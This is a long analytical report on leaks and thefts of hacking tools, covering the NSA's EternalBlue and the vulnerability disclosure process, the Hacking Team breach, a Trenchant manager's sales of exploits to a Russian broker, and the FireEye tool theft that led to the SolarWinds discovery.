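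The members first consider the risk of keeping the flaw secret. They ask how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much harm an attacker could do with it, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against what intelligence or evidence the flaw could provide and whether the government could get it another way. They also consider the effect on relations with companies and other countries.

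The charter's main change was to publish all this, so outsiders can now at least argue about the criteria. The Washington Times (2017) called the charter the first public explanation of how the government makes the decision. The charter also commits the government to reconsider each year every flaw it keeps secret, and to produce an annual report with an unclassified summary.

Large gaps remain. The charter is a policy rather than a law, so a president can change it. It exempts flaws covered by a confidentiality agreement, for example with a foreign partner or a company that sells exploits. The NSA serves as the secretariat even though it is one of the agencies with the most to lose from disclosure. Outsiders also have very little data on the results. The government has said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had chosen to keep in earlier years. That suggests the yearly reviews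 have some effect, but the government hasn't said how many flaws it still holds, so outsiders can't tell whether 39 is most of them or very few.

It is also unclear whether the charter would have changed anything for EternalBlue. A version of the process existed while the NSA was using the tool, and the government has not said whether the board ever considered it. With a yearly review, officials would have had to reconsider several times whether to disclose the flaw, but they could have reached the same decision each time.

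The number of flaws is becoming a problem in itself. Healey and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* (September 2026) that AI systems will find so many flaws that the process has to change. The government has set up a separate clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to help companies confirm and fix flaws that AI finds (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). A monthly meeting of ten agencies can probably handle dozens of difficult cases a year, but it is hard to see how it could handle thousands.

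### The argument over stockpiling

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for hoarding software flaws. In a Microsoft blog post, he compared the theft of the NSA's tools to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen" and noted that flaws the CIA had kept had also appeared on WikiLeaks that year. He wanted an international agreement, a "Digital Geneva Convention", requiring governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them.

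The missile comparison is only partly right. Unlike a missile, a stolen exploit can be copied and given to everyone. But the NSA could come close to disabling the stolen exploits by telling Microsoft about the flaws they used, and it appears to have done so, though late. It knew from August 2016 that somebody had at least some of its tools. If it had told Microsoft then, and a patch had taken two months, as it seems to have in early 2017, users would have had about seven months to install it before WannaCry instead of two. In the agency's defense, it may not have known until January that the Windows tools had been stolen, because, as Schneier observes, investigators can tell what a thief had access to but not which of it the thief took.

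Intelligence officials reply that they need some flaws for their work and already disclose many. One official quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" for the sake of security. Officials also say that disclosing every flaw would amount to disarming alone, since rivals would keep theirs. Russo is sympathetic and says Microsoft's proposal leaves little room for the needs of intelligence work. He suggests that an agreement might define "cyberattack" so vaguely that it has little effect and spying continues much as before.

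Leaving a flaw unreported does the public little harm if others rarely find it and the holder can keep it secret. RAND, a research organisation, studied a private collection of exploits and estimated in 2017 that outsiders find about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. In the same year, Harvard researchers studied publicly reported flaws and put the rate at 15% to 20%. Over the five years for which the NSA is said to have held EternalBlue, the first rate implies a 25% chance that somebody else would find a given flaw, and the second a chance of between 56% and 67%. The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and that all flaws are alike, and neither is quite true. RAND's sample looks more like an intelligence agency's collection, so the lower figure may be more accurate.

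Even at the lower rate of rediscovery, EternalBlue looks like a flaw that the NSA should have reported much earlier, because it affected one of the most widely used products in the world and could be used to spread a worm. Officials have a much better case for keeping a flaw secret when few people outside a target country use the product. The NSA's record at keeping secrets also matters, because a calculation that includes only rediscovery leaves out theft, which is what happened here.

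### Martin, Pho and the ban on Kaspersky

The FBI arrested Harold Martin two weeks after the first post. He worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting company, and had spent about three years in a support role with the NSA's hacking unit. Agents found about 50 terabytes of government data in his house, shed and car. In 2019 he pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information and was sentenced to nine years in prison. Prosecutors had no evidence that he opened the files after taking them home, and they never charged him with giving them to anyone. The Shadow Brokers kept posting messages with the same digital signature while he was in custody, so he is very unlikely to have been the publisher, although somebody could have stolen the tools from him.

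Nghia Pho wrote software for the same NSA unit and took classified material home between 2010 and 2015. He pleaded guilty in December 2017 and was sentenced to five and a half years in prison. The NSA's former director told the court that Pho's actions had forced the agency to abandon important work. No prosecutor publicly connected him to the Shadow Brokers either.

American newspapers reported in October 2017 that Russian hackers had obtained NSA files from an employee's home computer, apparently Pho's, with the help of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. Outsiders can't verify either these reports or Kaspersky's account. The company said its software had recognised NSA tools on a customer's machine in 2014 and uploaded an archive for analysis, as antivirus programs do with suspicious files. It said that its chief executive had ordered the archive deleted, and that the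 machine also had a backdoor through which a third party could have taken the files.

The Department of Homeland Security had already ordered civilian agencies in September 2017 to remove Kaspersky products. It argued that antivirus software has deep access to a computer and that Russian law could compel the company to help Russian spies. Congress extended the ban to the whole federal government in December, and Kaspersky failed to overturn it in court. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky software to American customers, and the company closed its US business.

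The Shadow Brokers leak was not the stated reason for any of these measures, and no public evidence shows that the leaked tools passed through Kaspersky. The company had reported Martin to the NSA after he sent its researchers strange messages on Twitter, and that report led the FBI to him. Booz Allen, which had employed both Martin and Edward Snowden, dismissed Martin and remained a major government contractor. The two companies' different treatment probably has more to do with Russia than with who lost the files. The US government could demand better behaviour from Booz Allen, but no promise from Kaspersky could remove the risk of pressure from the Russian state.

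### Who the Shadow Brokers were

Fifteen months after the first post, investigators still didn't know whether an outsider had hacked the NSA, an insider had leaked the tools, or both, according to a New York Times report cited by Sophos. US prosecutors have not publicly charged anyone with the release.

In May 2017 Schneier, a security specialist without access to the secret evidence, tried to work out who was behind the leak. He thought a whistleblower would have published at once, with documents about what the NSA was doing, instead of waiting three years and releasing mostly code. Criminals, he reasoned, would have used the tools themselves. That left a government, and Russia was his leading candidate, though he noted that stolen tools are far more useful to a spy agency while they stay secret. A common explanation for why Russia would release them anyway is that it wanted to warn the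 United States against retaliating for the hacking of the Democratic Party in 2016. This fits the timing, but nobody has produced public evidence for it.

The firewall tools could have come from a server that the NSA used for its attacks. Files about an operation against the banking network SWIFT seem to have come from a computer inside the agency, so Schneier concluded that there was almost certainly more than one source. *Is the Shadow Brokers leak the latest in a series?* (2016) found similarities with earlier leaks of NSA documents that did not come from Snowden, and suggested an unknown second leaker. Such a leaker would explain how internal files got out, but not who published them. In late 2017 some officials feared that a leaker was still working at the agency.

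## Two makers of commercial hacking tools: Hacking Team and Trenchant

Governments also buy hacking tools from private companies, which have to guard them as closely as the NSA does. In July 2015 an outsider broke into one of these companies, Hacking Team of Milan, and published nearly everything it had. Between 2022 and 2025 a senior manager at Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, stole at least eight tools and sold them to a Russian broker.

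### The Hacking Team files

Hacking Team sold spyware called Remote Control System to police forces and intelligence agencies. Once installed on a target's phone or computer, it let the customer read messages, record calls and switch on the microphone. Early on 6 July 2015, an intruder took over the company's Twitter account and posted a link to about 400 gigabytes of its internal files. The files included contracts, invoices, a client list, the spyware's source code and more than a million emails.

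A hacker using the name Phineas Fisher, who had broken into Hacking Team's competitor Gamma Group the year before, claimed responsibility. The hacker later wrote that the aim was to expose Hacking Team's part in human rights abuses. Motherboard reported in 2018 that the Italian investigation had ended without identifying the hacker.

The files let anyone check what the company had said about its customers. In 2014 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that the Ethiopian government had apparently used the spyware against Ethiopian journalists abroad. Hacking Team would not say who its customers were, but its records showed that an Ethiopian security agency had paid it $1 million. They also contained a €960,000 contract with Sudan's intelligence service, although the company had told a UN panel in early 2015 that it was not selling to Sudan. That statement was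 hardly candid, though it may have been literally true, since the company had suspended the Sudanese account a few weeks earlier.

The client list also included Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the FBI. Police forces have lawful uses for spyware, so a sale doesn't prove abuse. The evidence of abuse is strongest for Ethiopia, where Citizen Lab had found the spyware in messages sent to journalists. Human Rights Watch found from the emails that Hacking Team suspended Ethiopia's service after a second Citizen Lab report, then negotiated to resume it. The company said it had broken no law, which is plausible for most of these sales because Italy did not generally require a licence to export such software before 2015.

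### How fast criminals and software makers reacted

The files also contained working exploits for several zero-days. The most serious was in Adobe Flash, a program that many web browsers then used to play videos and games. An attacker could take over a person's computer just by getting them to visit a malicious page. By 7 July criminals had added the exploit to several exploit kits, which are ready-made packages that other criminals rent to infect visitors to websites. The security company Malwarebytes called this one of the fastest cases it had documented. FireEye reported that within days two Chinese spying groups were also sending the exploit to their targets.

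Adobe released a patch on 8 July. Researchers then found two more Flash exploits in the files, and criminals were using one of them before Adobe patched it.

| Flaw in the leaked files | Patch | Days after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, first flaw | 8 July 2015 | 2 |
| Flash, two further flaws | 14 July | 8 |
| Windows fonts, first flaw | 14 July | 8 |
| Windows fonts, second flaw | 20 July | 14 |

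Two weeks is very quick for a set of patches like this. Adobe and Microsoft had the exploits and knew that attackers had them too. Users were still less protected than they later were against EternalBlue, because Microsoft patched that flaw before the exploit leaked. Nobody has a reliable count of the computers that criminals infected with the Flash exploits.

At least one of the exploits was in use before the leak. The security company Trend Micro found attacks in South Korea and Japan that had used the first Flash exploit on 1 July. The attacker could have been a Hacking Team customer or someone else who had bought the same exploit, since the company got some of its exploits from freelancers. Ars Technica reported that Hacking Team had paid one Russian seller $45,000 for a Flash exploit in 2013.

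The spyware's source code stayed useful for much longer than the exploits, because no single patch could disable it. In 2017 F-Secure, a Finnish security company, reported that a group called Callisto had used the leaked spyware against targets in eastern Europe and the South Caucasus. The British and American governments later linked the group to Russia's security service, the FSB. In 2020, five years after the leak, Kaspersky reported that a spying campaign had used a modified piece of Hacking Team's code against diplomats and non-governmental organisations. This piece hides in the software that starts a computer, where it can survive a complete reinstallation of Windows.

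### Hacking Team's customers and its export licence

On the day of the leak, Hacking Team told its customers to stop using Remote Control System, according to Motherboard. Two days later it warned publicly that enough code had leaked for anyone with the necessary skill, including terrorists, to use the spyware against any target. Some customers also faced political trouble. The head of Cyprus's intelligence service resigned within a week. In South Korea, opposition politicians accused the spy agency of using the software on citizens, which the agency denied. An agency employee involved with the software took his own life.

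The Italian export licence came later and is harder to connect with the leak. In late 2014 the economic development ministry briefly stopped Hacking Team's exports over human rights concerns, then relented after the company lobbied officials. From January 2015 European rules required a licence to export this kind of spyware outside the EU. That spring the ministry gave Hacking Team a global licence, which let it sell to dozens of approved countries without seeking permission for each sale.

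The ministry revoked the global licence on 31 March 2016, almost nine months after the leak, reportedly citing changed political circumstances. Hacking Team could still sell within the EU, but needed permission for each sale elsewhere. Many people connected the decision with Egypt, one of the approved countries, where an Italian student, Giulio Regeni, had been found tortured and murdered in February. His death probably explains the timing better than the leak does. But the Italian public had learned from the leak who the customers were, which must have made the licence harder to defend.

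The company survived for several more years. ESET, a Slovak security company, found new versions of the spyware that Hacking Team's own developers had built as late as October 2017. Motherboard reported that an investor apparently linked to Saudi Arabia had bought 20% of the company after the breach. In 2019 another Italian firm, InTheCyber, took over Hacking Team and merged it into a new company, Memento Labs. David Vincenzetti, who co-founded Hacking Team and ran it for most of its existence, declared it dead in 2020.

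Memento Labs went on selling spyware. In October 2025 Kaspersky reported finding a program called Dante in attacks on organisations and individuals in Russia and Belarus, and identified Memento as the maker. The same attackers had used a zero-day in Google's Chrome browser in March 2025 against Russian media, universities and government bodies. Kaspersky did not see Dante in the March campaign, but found similar code in the tools used.

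Memento's chief executive, Paolo Lezzi, confirmed to TechCrunch that Dante was his company's. Some readers might otherwise have doubted Kaspersky's attribution, because it was reporting on attacks against its own country. Lezzi blamed a government customer for using an outdated version of the software, and said Memento had already asked customers to stop using its Windows spyware.

### What Peter Williams sold

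Trenchant grew out of two Australian companies, Azimuth and Linchpin Labs, that L3Harris bought in 2018. The journalist Kim Zetter explains in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zero Day, 2025) that Trenchant sells exploits and other hacking tools only to the US government and selected allies. Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's equivalent of the NSA before he joined the business. When he became general manager in October 2024, he had already been selling tools stolen from the company for two and a half years.

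The buyer was Operation Zero, an exploit broker in St Petersburg. Exploit brokers buy exploits from the people who find them and resell them, usually to governments. Operation Zero advertises the Russian government as a customer. Williams first wrote to the company in April 2022 under the name John Taylor, and signed a separate contract for each tool. The first contract was worth about $240,000. Operation Zero promised him $2 million in a contract from December 2023 and $500,000 in the last one, in June 2025.

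The broker paid part of the price after checking that a tool worked, and promised more if it kept working. In one case Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. These terms are sensible for a product that a patch can make worthless overnight. They also gave Williams, a Trenchant manager, a financial interest in keeping his employer's stolen tools usable.

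Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, which made it hard for an outsider to break in. But Williams, a manager with permission to use the network, copied the tools onto a portable drive in the Washington and Sydney offices. Before sending them on, he removed anything that would identify him or the company.

The court papers call the tools "cyber-exploit components" and do not name the software they attacked. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes all eight as zero-day exploits. Neither account reveals whether anyone has told the software's makers about the flaws.

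### The investigation that he supervised

In October 2024 Trenchant learned, probably from the FBI, that a foreign broker was selling part of one of its products. The company opened an inquiry and had Williams oversee the employee who ran it. The inquiry found no break-in. The only rule violation it reported was that a former employee had connected a device from the isolated network to the internet.

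In February 2025 Williams suspended a Trenchant employee in London, whom the company later fired. The employee told TechCrunch that colleagues said he was suspected of leaking Chrome exploits, which he denied. It isn't known whether Williams sold any Chrome exploits. According to Zero Day, prosecutors say Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's conduct.

Williams also had early evidence that the tools were spreading, because he recognised that a South Korean broker had code he had written and sold. He afterwards sold the Russians at least one more tool. In June 2025, during the FBI investigation, he signed the $500,000 contract and delivered the exploit. In July he told agents that the most likely thief was somebody with access who had copied the material onto a portable device. In August they confronted him with the evidence, and he admitted that he had stolen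 the material this way.

Ten months had passed since Trenchant first learned of the leak. Outside investigators would have had no reason to report to the thief, and they might have been quicker.

### The charges, the sentence and the $35 million

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025) lists two counts of theft of trade secrets, one for seven of the tools and the other for the eighth. Prosecutors did not charge Williams with espionage. In a trade-secrets case, they must prove that he took the material and knew it would injure the owner, but they don't have to prove what the buyer did with it, which is convenient when the details are secret.

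Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to counts that each carried up to ten years in prison. Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months on 24 February 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. Williams also had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods.

His contracts were worth up to $4 million, but he received about $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He spent more than $715,000 on holidays. During the same years he earned over $2.25 million from his job.

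The government put Trenchant's loss at $35 million. The figure came from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. It could be too low, because it leaves out the other six tools, or too high, because he was guessing in an interview, not calculating from the company's accounts. The company gave the court its own account of the damage under seal. Williams's lawyer complained that the defence got a summary of the losses only the day before sentencing, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

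The court later ordered Williams to pay $10 million in restitution to the victims, on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to pay. It cancelled the hearing at which the companies would have argued for their figures, so outsiders can't tell how it arrived at $10 million. Even on that lower estimate, he did far more damage to his employer than he earned from the sales.

The harm to anyone else is much less clear. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for Washington, said foreign hackers had "likely" used the exploits against numerous victims. By the sentencing, she was saying they would have let Russia into millions of devices, which is a claim about what the tools could do. Prosecutors have not publicly named a victim. They may have better evidence than they can show, since the intelligence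 agencies gave the court a sealed statement about the damage. Williams did acknowledge harming US and Australian intelligence services.

Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products and not classified, that the broker also had private customers, and that Williams sold only the tools he thought least likely to do harm. The lawyer also said prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew the Russian government would get the tools or intended it to. This defence is weak because Williams knew the trade well, the broker advertised its Russian government business, and he had already seen his code turn up with another broker.

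### Sanctions on Operation Zero

On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury and State Department imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and a company of his in the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury also sanctioned four others, including a second exploit broker and a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals with ransomware. The Treasury said Operation Zero had resold some of Trenchant's tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom it did not name. Operation Zero had also offered rewards for exploits against American-built software, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

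This was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law against foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, serious thefts of American trade secrets. Its sponsors mainly had China in mind, according to *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. The law requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on each company. Operation Zero's penalties included a freeze on any property in the United States and a ban on loans, investment and banking transactions. The firm thinks the case shows that the government will pursue a broker who resells stolen tools as well as the person who stole them.

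The sanctions probably have little direct effect on Operation Zero. The broker paid Williams in cryptocurrency and serves customers outside NATO, and the State Department thinks Zelenyuk set up the Emirati company partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian banks. The new measures may do more to discourage people from selling to the broker. An American researcher who sells Operation Zero a flaw now violates sanctions, even if the researcher discovered the flaw rather than stealing it.

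### Coruna

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Coruna* (2026), which describes an iPhone hacking kit that had changed hands repeatedly. The kit contained 23 exploits arranged into five chains. An attacker usually needs a chain because an iPhone has several layers of protection and each exploit gets past one. The kit worked on iPhones running versions of Apple's software released between September 2019 and December 2023.

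Google followed three users of the kit during 2025:

| When Google saw it | Who was using it | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of an unnamed surveillance company | A few selected people |
| Summer | A suspected Russian spying group | Selected iPhone users visiting hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | Criminals operating from China | Anyone who opened their fake finance websites on a vulnerable iPhone |

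The criminals were looking for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. Another security company, iVerify, had found the kit independently and published its own analysis the same day, according to SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks*.

Google does not name the maker. The link to Trenchant comes from two former L3Harris employees, who told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built the kit, at least in part. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* quotes the TechCrunch report and adds that both former employees knew about the company's iPhone tools. Google found that the developers had written their notes in native English, which fits this account but would also fit many other companies. The claim is credible, but no known court document or company statement confirms it.

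It is even less certain that Williams sold the kit, though some of the dates fit. His $2 million contract dates from December 2023, the same month as the last iPhone software version that Coruna could attack. The price matched a reward that Operation Zero had advertised that September, apparently in a post about exploits for mobile phones. The broker sells to the Russian government, and a suspected Russian group had the kit by the summer of 2025.

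But this evidence is all circumstantial. Williams admitted to eight components and Coruna has 23 exploits, so he can't have supplied the whole kit unless some components contained several exploits. A target could also have captured the kit from an attack and passed it on, as Symantec suspects happened with the NSA's tools. Google says it doesn't know how the kit spread but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch*, a commentary on the report, also says the route remains unclear despite the Williams case.

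The kit remained useful long after the flaws it exploited were fixed. In January 2024, Apple patched the flaw that Coruna used to get into the newest phones it could attack. The Ukrainian campaign came about a year and a half later, and the Chinese criminals were using the same exploit almost two years after the patch. The attackers could reach only people who had not updated their phones, but there were evidently enough of them to be worth the effort. Updating doesn't remove all of the danger, because the groups that have the kit can reuse its techniques with newly discovered flaws.

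### Who learned of the leaks, and who paid

Everyone learned of the Hacking Team breach at the same time. Criminals got the exploits, but so did Adobe and Microsoft, and the people the spyware had targeted could find out who had bought it. In the Trenchant case, Operation Zero knew of the leak two and a half years before Trenchant did, and the public found out a year after that. Software makers may still not know which flaws were involved.

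This secrecy makes it impossible to measure how long Trenchant's tools stayed usable. The broker was willing to pay for continued support, which suggests that it expected them to work for months. Patches for Hacking Team's Flash and Windows exploits were available within two weeks of the leak, but far more attackers had those exploits before then. A secret sale to one broker may do less total damage than a public leak, at least until the broker's customers start passing the tools on.

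The public theft also did some good that the secret one could not. Journalists and human rights groups used Hacking Team's emails to document sales to abusive governments, and Italians could see what their ministry had licensed. The public learned nothing from Operation Zero's purchases about how Trenchant or its customers behaved.

Hacking Team lost its independence and eventually its name because of its leak, whereas L3Harris has been largely unharmed. L3Harris's annual revenue is over $20 billion, so even a loss of $35 million would be less than 0.2% of a year's sales. The company is treated as a victim in the criminal case. An expert quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) asked whether sensitive government customers could still trust it, and John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab called for more congressional oversight of the industry. But no government is known to have dropped Trenchant as a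 supplier. In other cases, companies have cut off partners over suspected leaks, as Microsoft did in its early-warning programme for software flaws.

Phineas Fisher has never been publicly identified. Williams is serving a sentence of more than seven years and faces deportation to Australia afterwards. The London employee lost his job over a leak he says he had nothing to do with. In both cases, the people whose devices were hacked have received no known compensation, and Williams owes restitution only to his former employer and its parent company.

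## The theft of FireEye's testing tools in 2020

The security company FireEye was far more open about a theft in December 2020 than Trenchant, which has never told the public which tools Williams stole. Within about three weeks of noticing a break-in, FireEye announced that hackers had stolen its attack tools and gave everyone the means to detect them. Its shares fell 13% the next day but reached a five-year high two weeks later. It is the most encouraging case for anyone who thinks prompt disclosure benefits a company, although much of the recovery had other causes.

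### Why a security company keeps attack tools

A red team is a group of penetration testers who imitate a real attacker so that the customer's staff can learn to spot and stop one. FireEye had been doing this work for more than 15 years (FireEye, 2020). Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told investors that it ran over 500 such tests a year (*Q4 2020 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2021). The company also investigated more than 1,000 real break-ins a year. Its red team copied the methods it saw there, and Mandia said that the attackers did almost all of the team's research and development.

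The stolen tools ranged from short scripts for surveying a network to complete attack kits like those anyone can download or buy. FireEye had already published many of them. Others were public tools that its staff had altered to get past basic security software, and FireEye had written the rest. A foreign intelligence service would therefore have gained little capability from the theft. Less skilled attackers could have gained more if the thieves had passed the tools on.

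### What FireEye found and what it announced

The first sign of the break-in was an alert in late November. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Employees often do this when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff checked and found that this employee had not. More than 100 people then worked on the investigation almost around the clock. They concluded that the intruders worked for a foreign intelligence service, partly because the intruders targeted specific people and information and used a combination of techniques that FireEye had not seen before.

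On 8 December FireEye published two blog posts and filed a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States. Board Cybersecurity (2020) reproduces the filing and gives the time as 4:01 pm, a minute after the New York stock markets closed. FireEye wrote that the intruders mainly wanted information about certain government customers. They had reached some internal systems, but the company had seen no evidence that they took data from the main systems holding customer information. It did not know whether they planned to use the tools or publish them.

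FireEye also said that none of the stolen tools contained a zero-day, which meant that software makers did not have to rush out patches and that customers could already get patches for the flaws the tools exploited. Outsiders could not check the claim, but a false one would have been risky, because the thieves could have disproved it by publishing the tools.

The blog post didn't include the date FireEye detected the attack, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Cybersecurity Firm FireEye Hit By 'Nation-State' Attack, Russia Suspected* (2020) noted, so readers couldn't judge how promptly the company had disclosed it. FireEye seems to have spent part of the time before the announcement preparing remedies. This delay left other organisations unprotected for longer, but an earlier announcement without remedies would have given them little to act on.

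### The detection rules and the list of flaws

FireEye released more than 300 countermeasures on the first day, mostly detection rules, and had more than 500 by February. It wrote them in common formats so that other companies' products could use them, and shared them with the Department of Homeland Security. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, directed defenders to the rules the same day in *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020). Palo Alto Networks, a competitor, called the release "a class act" and worked to add the protections to its own products.

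A detection rule describes something recognisable about a tool, such as a piece of its code or a pattern in the traffic it sends. Security software raises an alarm when it finds a match. The stolen tool still works and the flaw it exploits is still there, but anyone who uses the tool is more likely to get caught. Spies care about this because a single discovery can end their access to a network and expose their other operations.

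Detection rules help only organisations that install them and have somebody to act on the alarms. The thieves can also read published rules and alter the tools to avoid a match. Picus Security's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye's Red Team Tools* found that some of FireEye's rules relied only on an identifier inside the file, which an attacker could change without changing what the tool does. Rules that detect suspicious behaviour are harder to avoid. CISA stressed their value after its red team broke into an organisation and went undetected throughout the first phase of the test. But these rules cause more false alarms, because network administrators do many of the same things as intruders.

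Mandia's remarks to investors in February suggest that the rules had limited effect. He said the theft had no real impact on the red team's work. Defenders take a long time to catch up with any method, he said, so the team could still use the old tools. If FireEye could still use them against its customers' networks, the thieves presumably could too.

FireEye also published a list of 16 known flaws that people should patch to make the tools less effective. Qualys, a company that scans its customers' systems for flaws, then counted the unpatched instances of these flaws. *Unpacking the CVEs in the FireEye Breach* (Paturi, 2021) reports 7.5 million instances, of which eight flaws accounted for 99.84%. Five of the eight, all in Microsoft products, accounted for more than 99%. Microsoft had patched the oldest of the five in 2016.

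The total counts instances rather than computers, and one computer can have several. Even so, it shows that tools without zero-days can threaten a great many computers. Other attackers were already exploiting the same flaws, so most of this danger existed before the theft. The list may have helped most by getting people to install long-overdue patches.

### The SolarWinds discovery

When FireEye announced the theft, it still did not know how the intruders had got in. After following up nearly every other lead, its staff examined a server that ran Orion, a network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds. They took the program apart and found hidden code in its official updates, which gave the intruders a way into the networks of organisations that installed the updates. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day, with instructions for detecting the code.

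About 18,000 organisations had received the altered updates, some as early as March 2020. The intruders then broke into far fewer, which Mandia put at dozens. The victims included the US Treasury and Commerce departments. FireEye worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy, an internet company, to trigger a feature that shut down the hidden code, but this did not remove intruders already inside a network. In April 2021 the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

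The discovery greatly helped FireEye's reputation. The New York Times' *FireEye, a Top Cybersecurity Firm, Says It Was Hacked by a Nation-State* had predicted that the theft would be "a black eye" for the company. But on the earnings call in February, several Wall Street analysts thanked Mandia before asking their questions, and he told them that the episode had validated his company's expertise, CRN's *Kevin Mandia* reported. FireEye's finance chief said the company was the only one of 18,000 to have found the hidden code.

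This account gives FireEye slightly too much credit. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed suspicious traffic from an Orion server in May 2020. Mandiant, FireEye's consulting arm, helped to investigate, but nobody uncovered the wider campaign. Still, FireEye found the malicious code in December, and without its work the spying would probably have gone on for longer.

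### The costs

FireEye's share price fell when it disclosed the theft, then rose well above its earlier level:

| Date | Share price | Change since the close on 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2020, close | $15.52 | |
| 9 December, close | $13.49 | −13% |
| 23 December, five-year high | $25.53 | +64% |
| 24 December, midday | $22.16 | +43% |
| 2 February 2021, close | $21.70 | +40% |

The prices for 9 December come from the Associated Press (2020), those for later that month from Schaeffer's Investment Research's *FireEye Stock Falters Amid Follow-up To Massive Hacking Incident* (2020), and the last from CRN's report on the February results. The fall on 9 December is the best available measure of how investors reacted to the theft, because they did not yet know about SolarWinds. On 15 December, two days after FireEye published its discovery of the SolarWinds hack, its shares were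 still down 12%, according to Sherwood News (2020). They rose later, as did those of other security companies, probably because investors expected customers to spend more on security, so some of FireEye's gain was unrelated to its conduct.

The filing itself seems to have cost FireEye little, and the company may not have been required to make it. It used a section of the SEC's form for events that the rules do not specifically require companies to report. FireEye said in written answers, published in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Questions for Kevin Mandia, Chief Executive Officer, FireEye, Inc* (2021), that it knew of no general duty for security companies to share threat information with the government. Since December 2023, SEC rules have required most listed companies to report a serious cyber incident within four working days of deciding that it matters to investors.

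FireEye had over 9,600 customers, and none is publicly known to have left because of the theft. Cybersecurity Dive reported record revenue of $248 million for the last quarter of 2020, up 5% on the year before. But the quarter ended 23 days after FireEye announced the theft, so this revenue mostly reflects earlier sales. Customers had also paid in advance for $110 million of consulting work, $21 million more than three months earlier. The finance chief thought the SolarWinds attack had contributed only a little to the increase. These figures make a mass departure unlikely, but some customers may have left without saying so publicly.

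In 2021 FireEye sold its product business and its name, and became Mandiant. Google bought Mandiant the following year for $5.4 billion. Any damage the theft did to the company's reputation evidently did not deter buyers.

### Whether anyone used the stolen tools

On the day of the announcement, neither FireEye nor CISA knew of anyone using the tools maliciously. Mandia said the same to investors and to Congress in February 2021, and no confirmed case has become public since.

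This is good evidence that the tools did not spread widely. Many security companies were looking for them, and somebody would probably have noticed if the thieves had posted them online or criminals had used them in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence that the tools were never used in a few careful attacks. The thieves were skilled enough to hide for months in software updates on thousands of networks, and they could have altered the tools before using them. The rules might also fail to show where a tool came from, since FireEye had built some of its tools from public software.

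Patrick Wardle, a former NSA hacker, told The New York Times that the tools would let a government attack risky targets without using its own best software or being easily identified. If the thieves used them this way and did it well, the victims might have blamed somebody else. But the thieves already had excellent tools of their own and had been looking mainly for information about government customers, so they may have had little use for FireEye's.

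Tools that FireEye had released for free may have been more useful to attackers than those stolen from it. In 2019 it published two programs that automated a way of stealing the keys to an organisation's cloud accounts. The SolarWinds attackers used the same technique, and Senator Ron Wyden asked FireEye what it had done to warn people. The company replied that it had not used its formal process for reporting software flaws because it considered this a technique, not a flaw. It had mentioned the technique informally to a Microsoft employee and in talks, including one at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters.

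There is no public evidence that the attackers used FireEye's programs, and other researchers had described the technique in 2017. But the reply is not very satisfying, because Microsoft could have made the technique harder to use or easier to detect whether or not anyone called it a flaw, and an informal conversation is a weak way to ask for such changes.

### Whether disclosure paid

The company did well after disclosing the theft, but the disclosure may not have been the reason. FireEye found the SolarWinds code by investigating its own break-in, which it would presumably have done even if it had kept the theft secret. The disclosure did make the second announcement easier, because the company no longer had to hide why it had examined Orion.

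The 13% fall also doesn't measure what FireEye lost by being open, since the shares might have fallen further if somebody else had revealed the theft. Earlier research found larger falls after outsiders exposed an attack than after a company disclosed one itself, but this could be because companies hide their worst attacks. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint by Marechal, Celeny and colleagues covering 2012 to 2022, found no statistically significant effect across the market after correcting for biases in the usual method. These results are too uncertain to promise a company that candour will help its share price.

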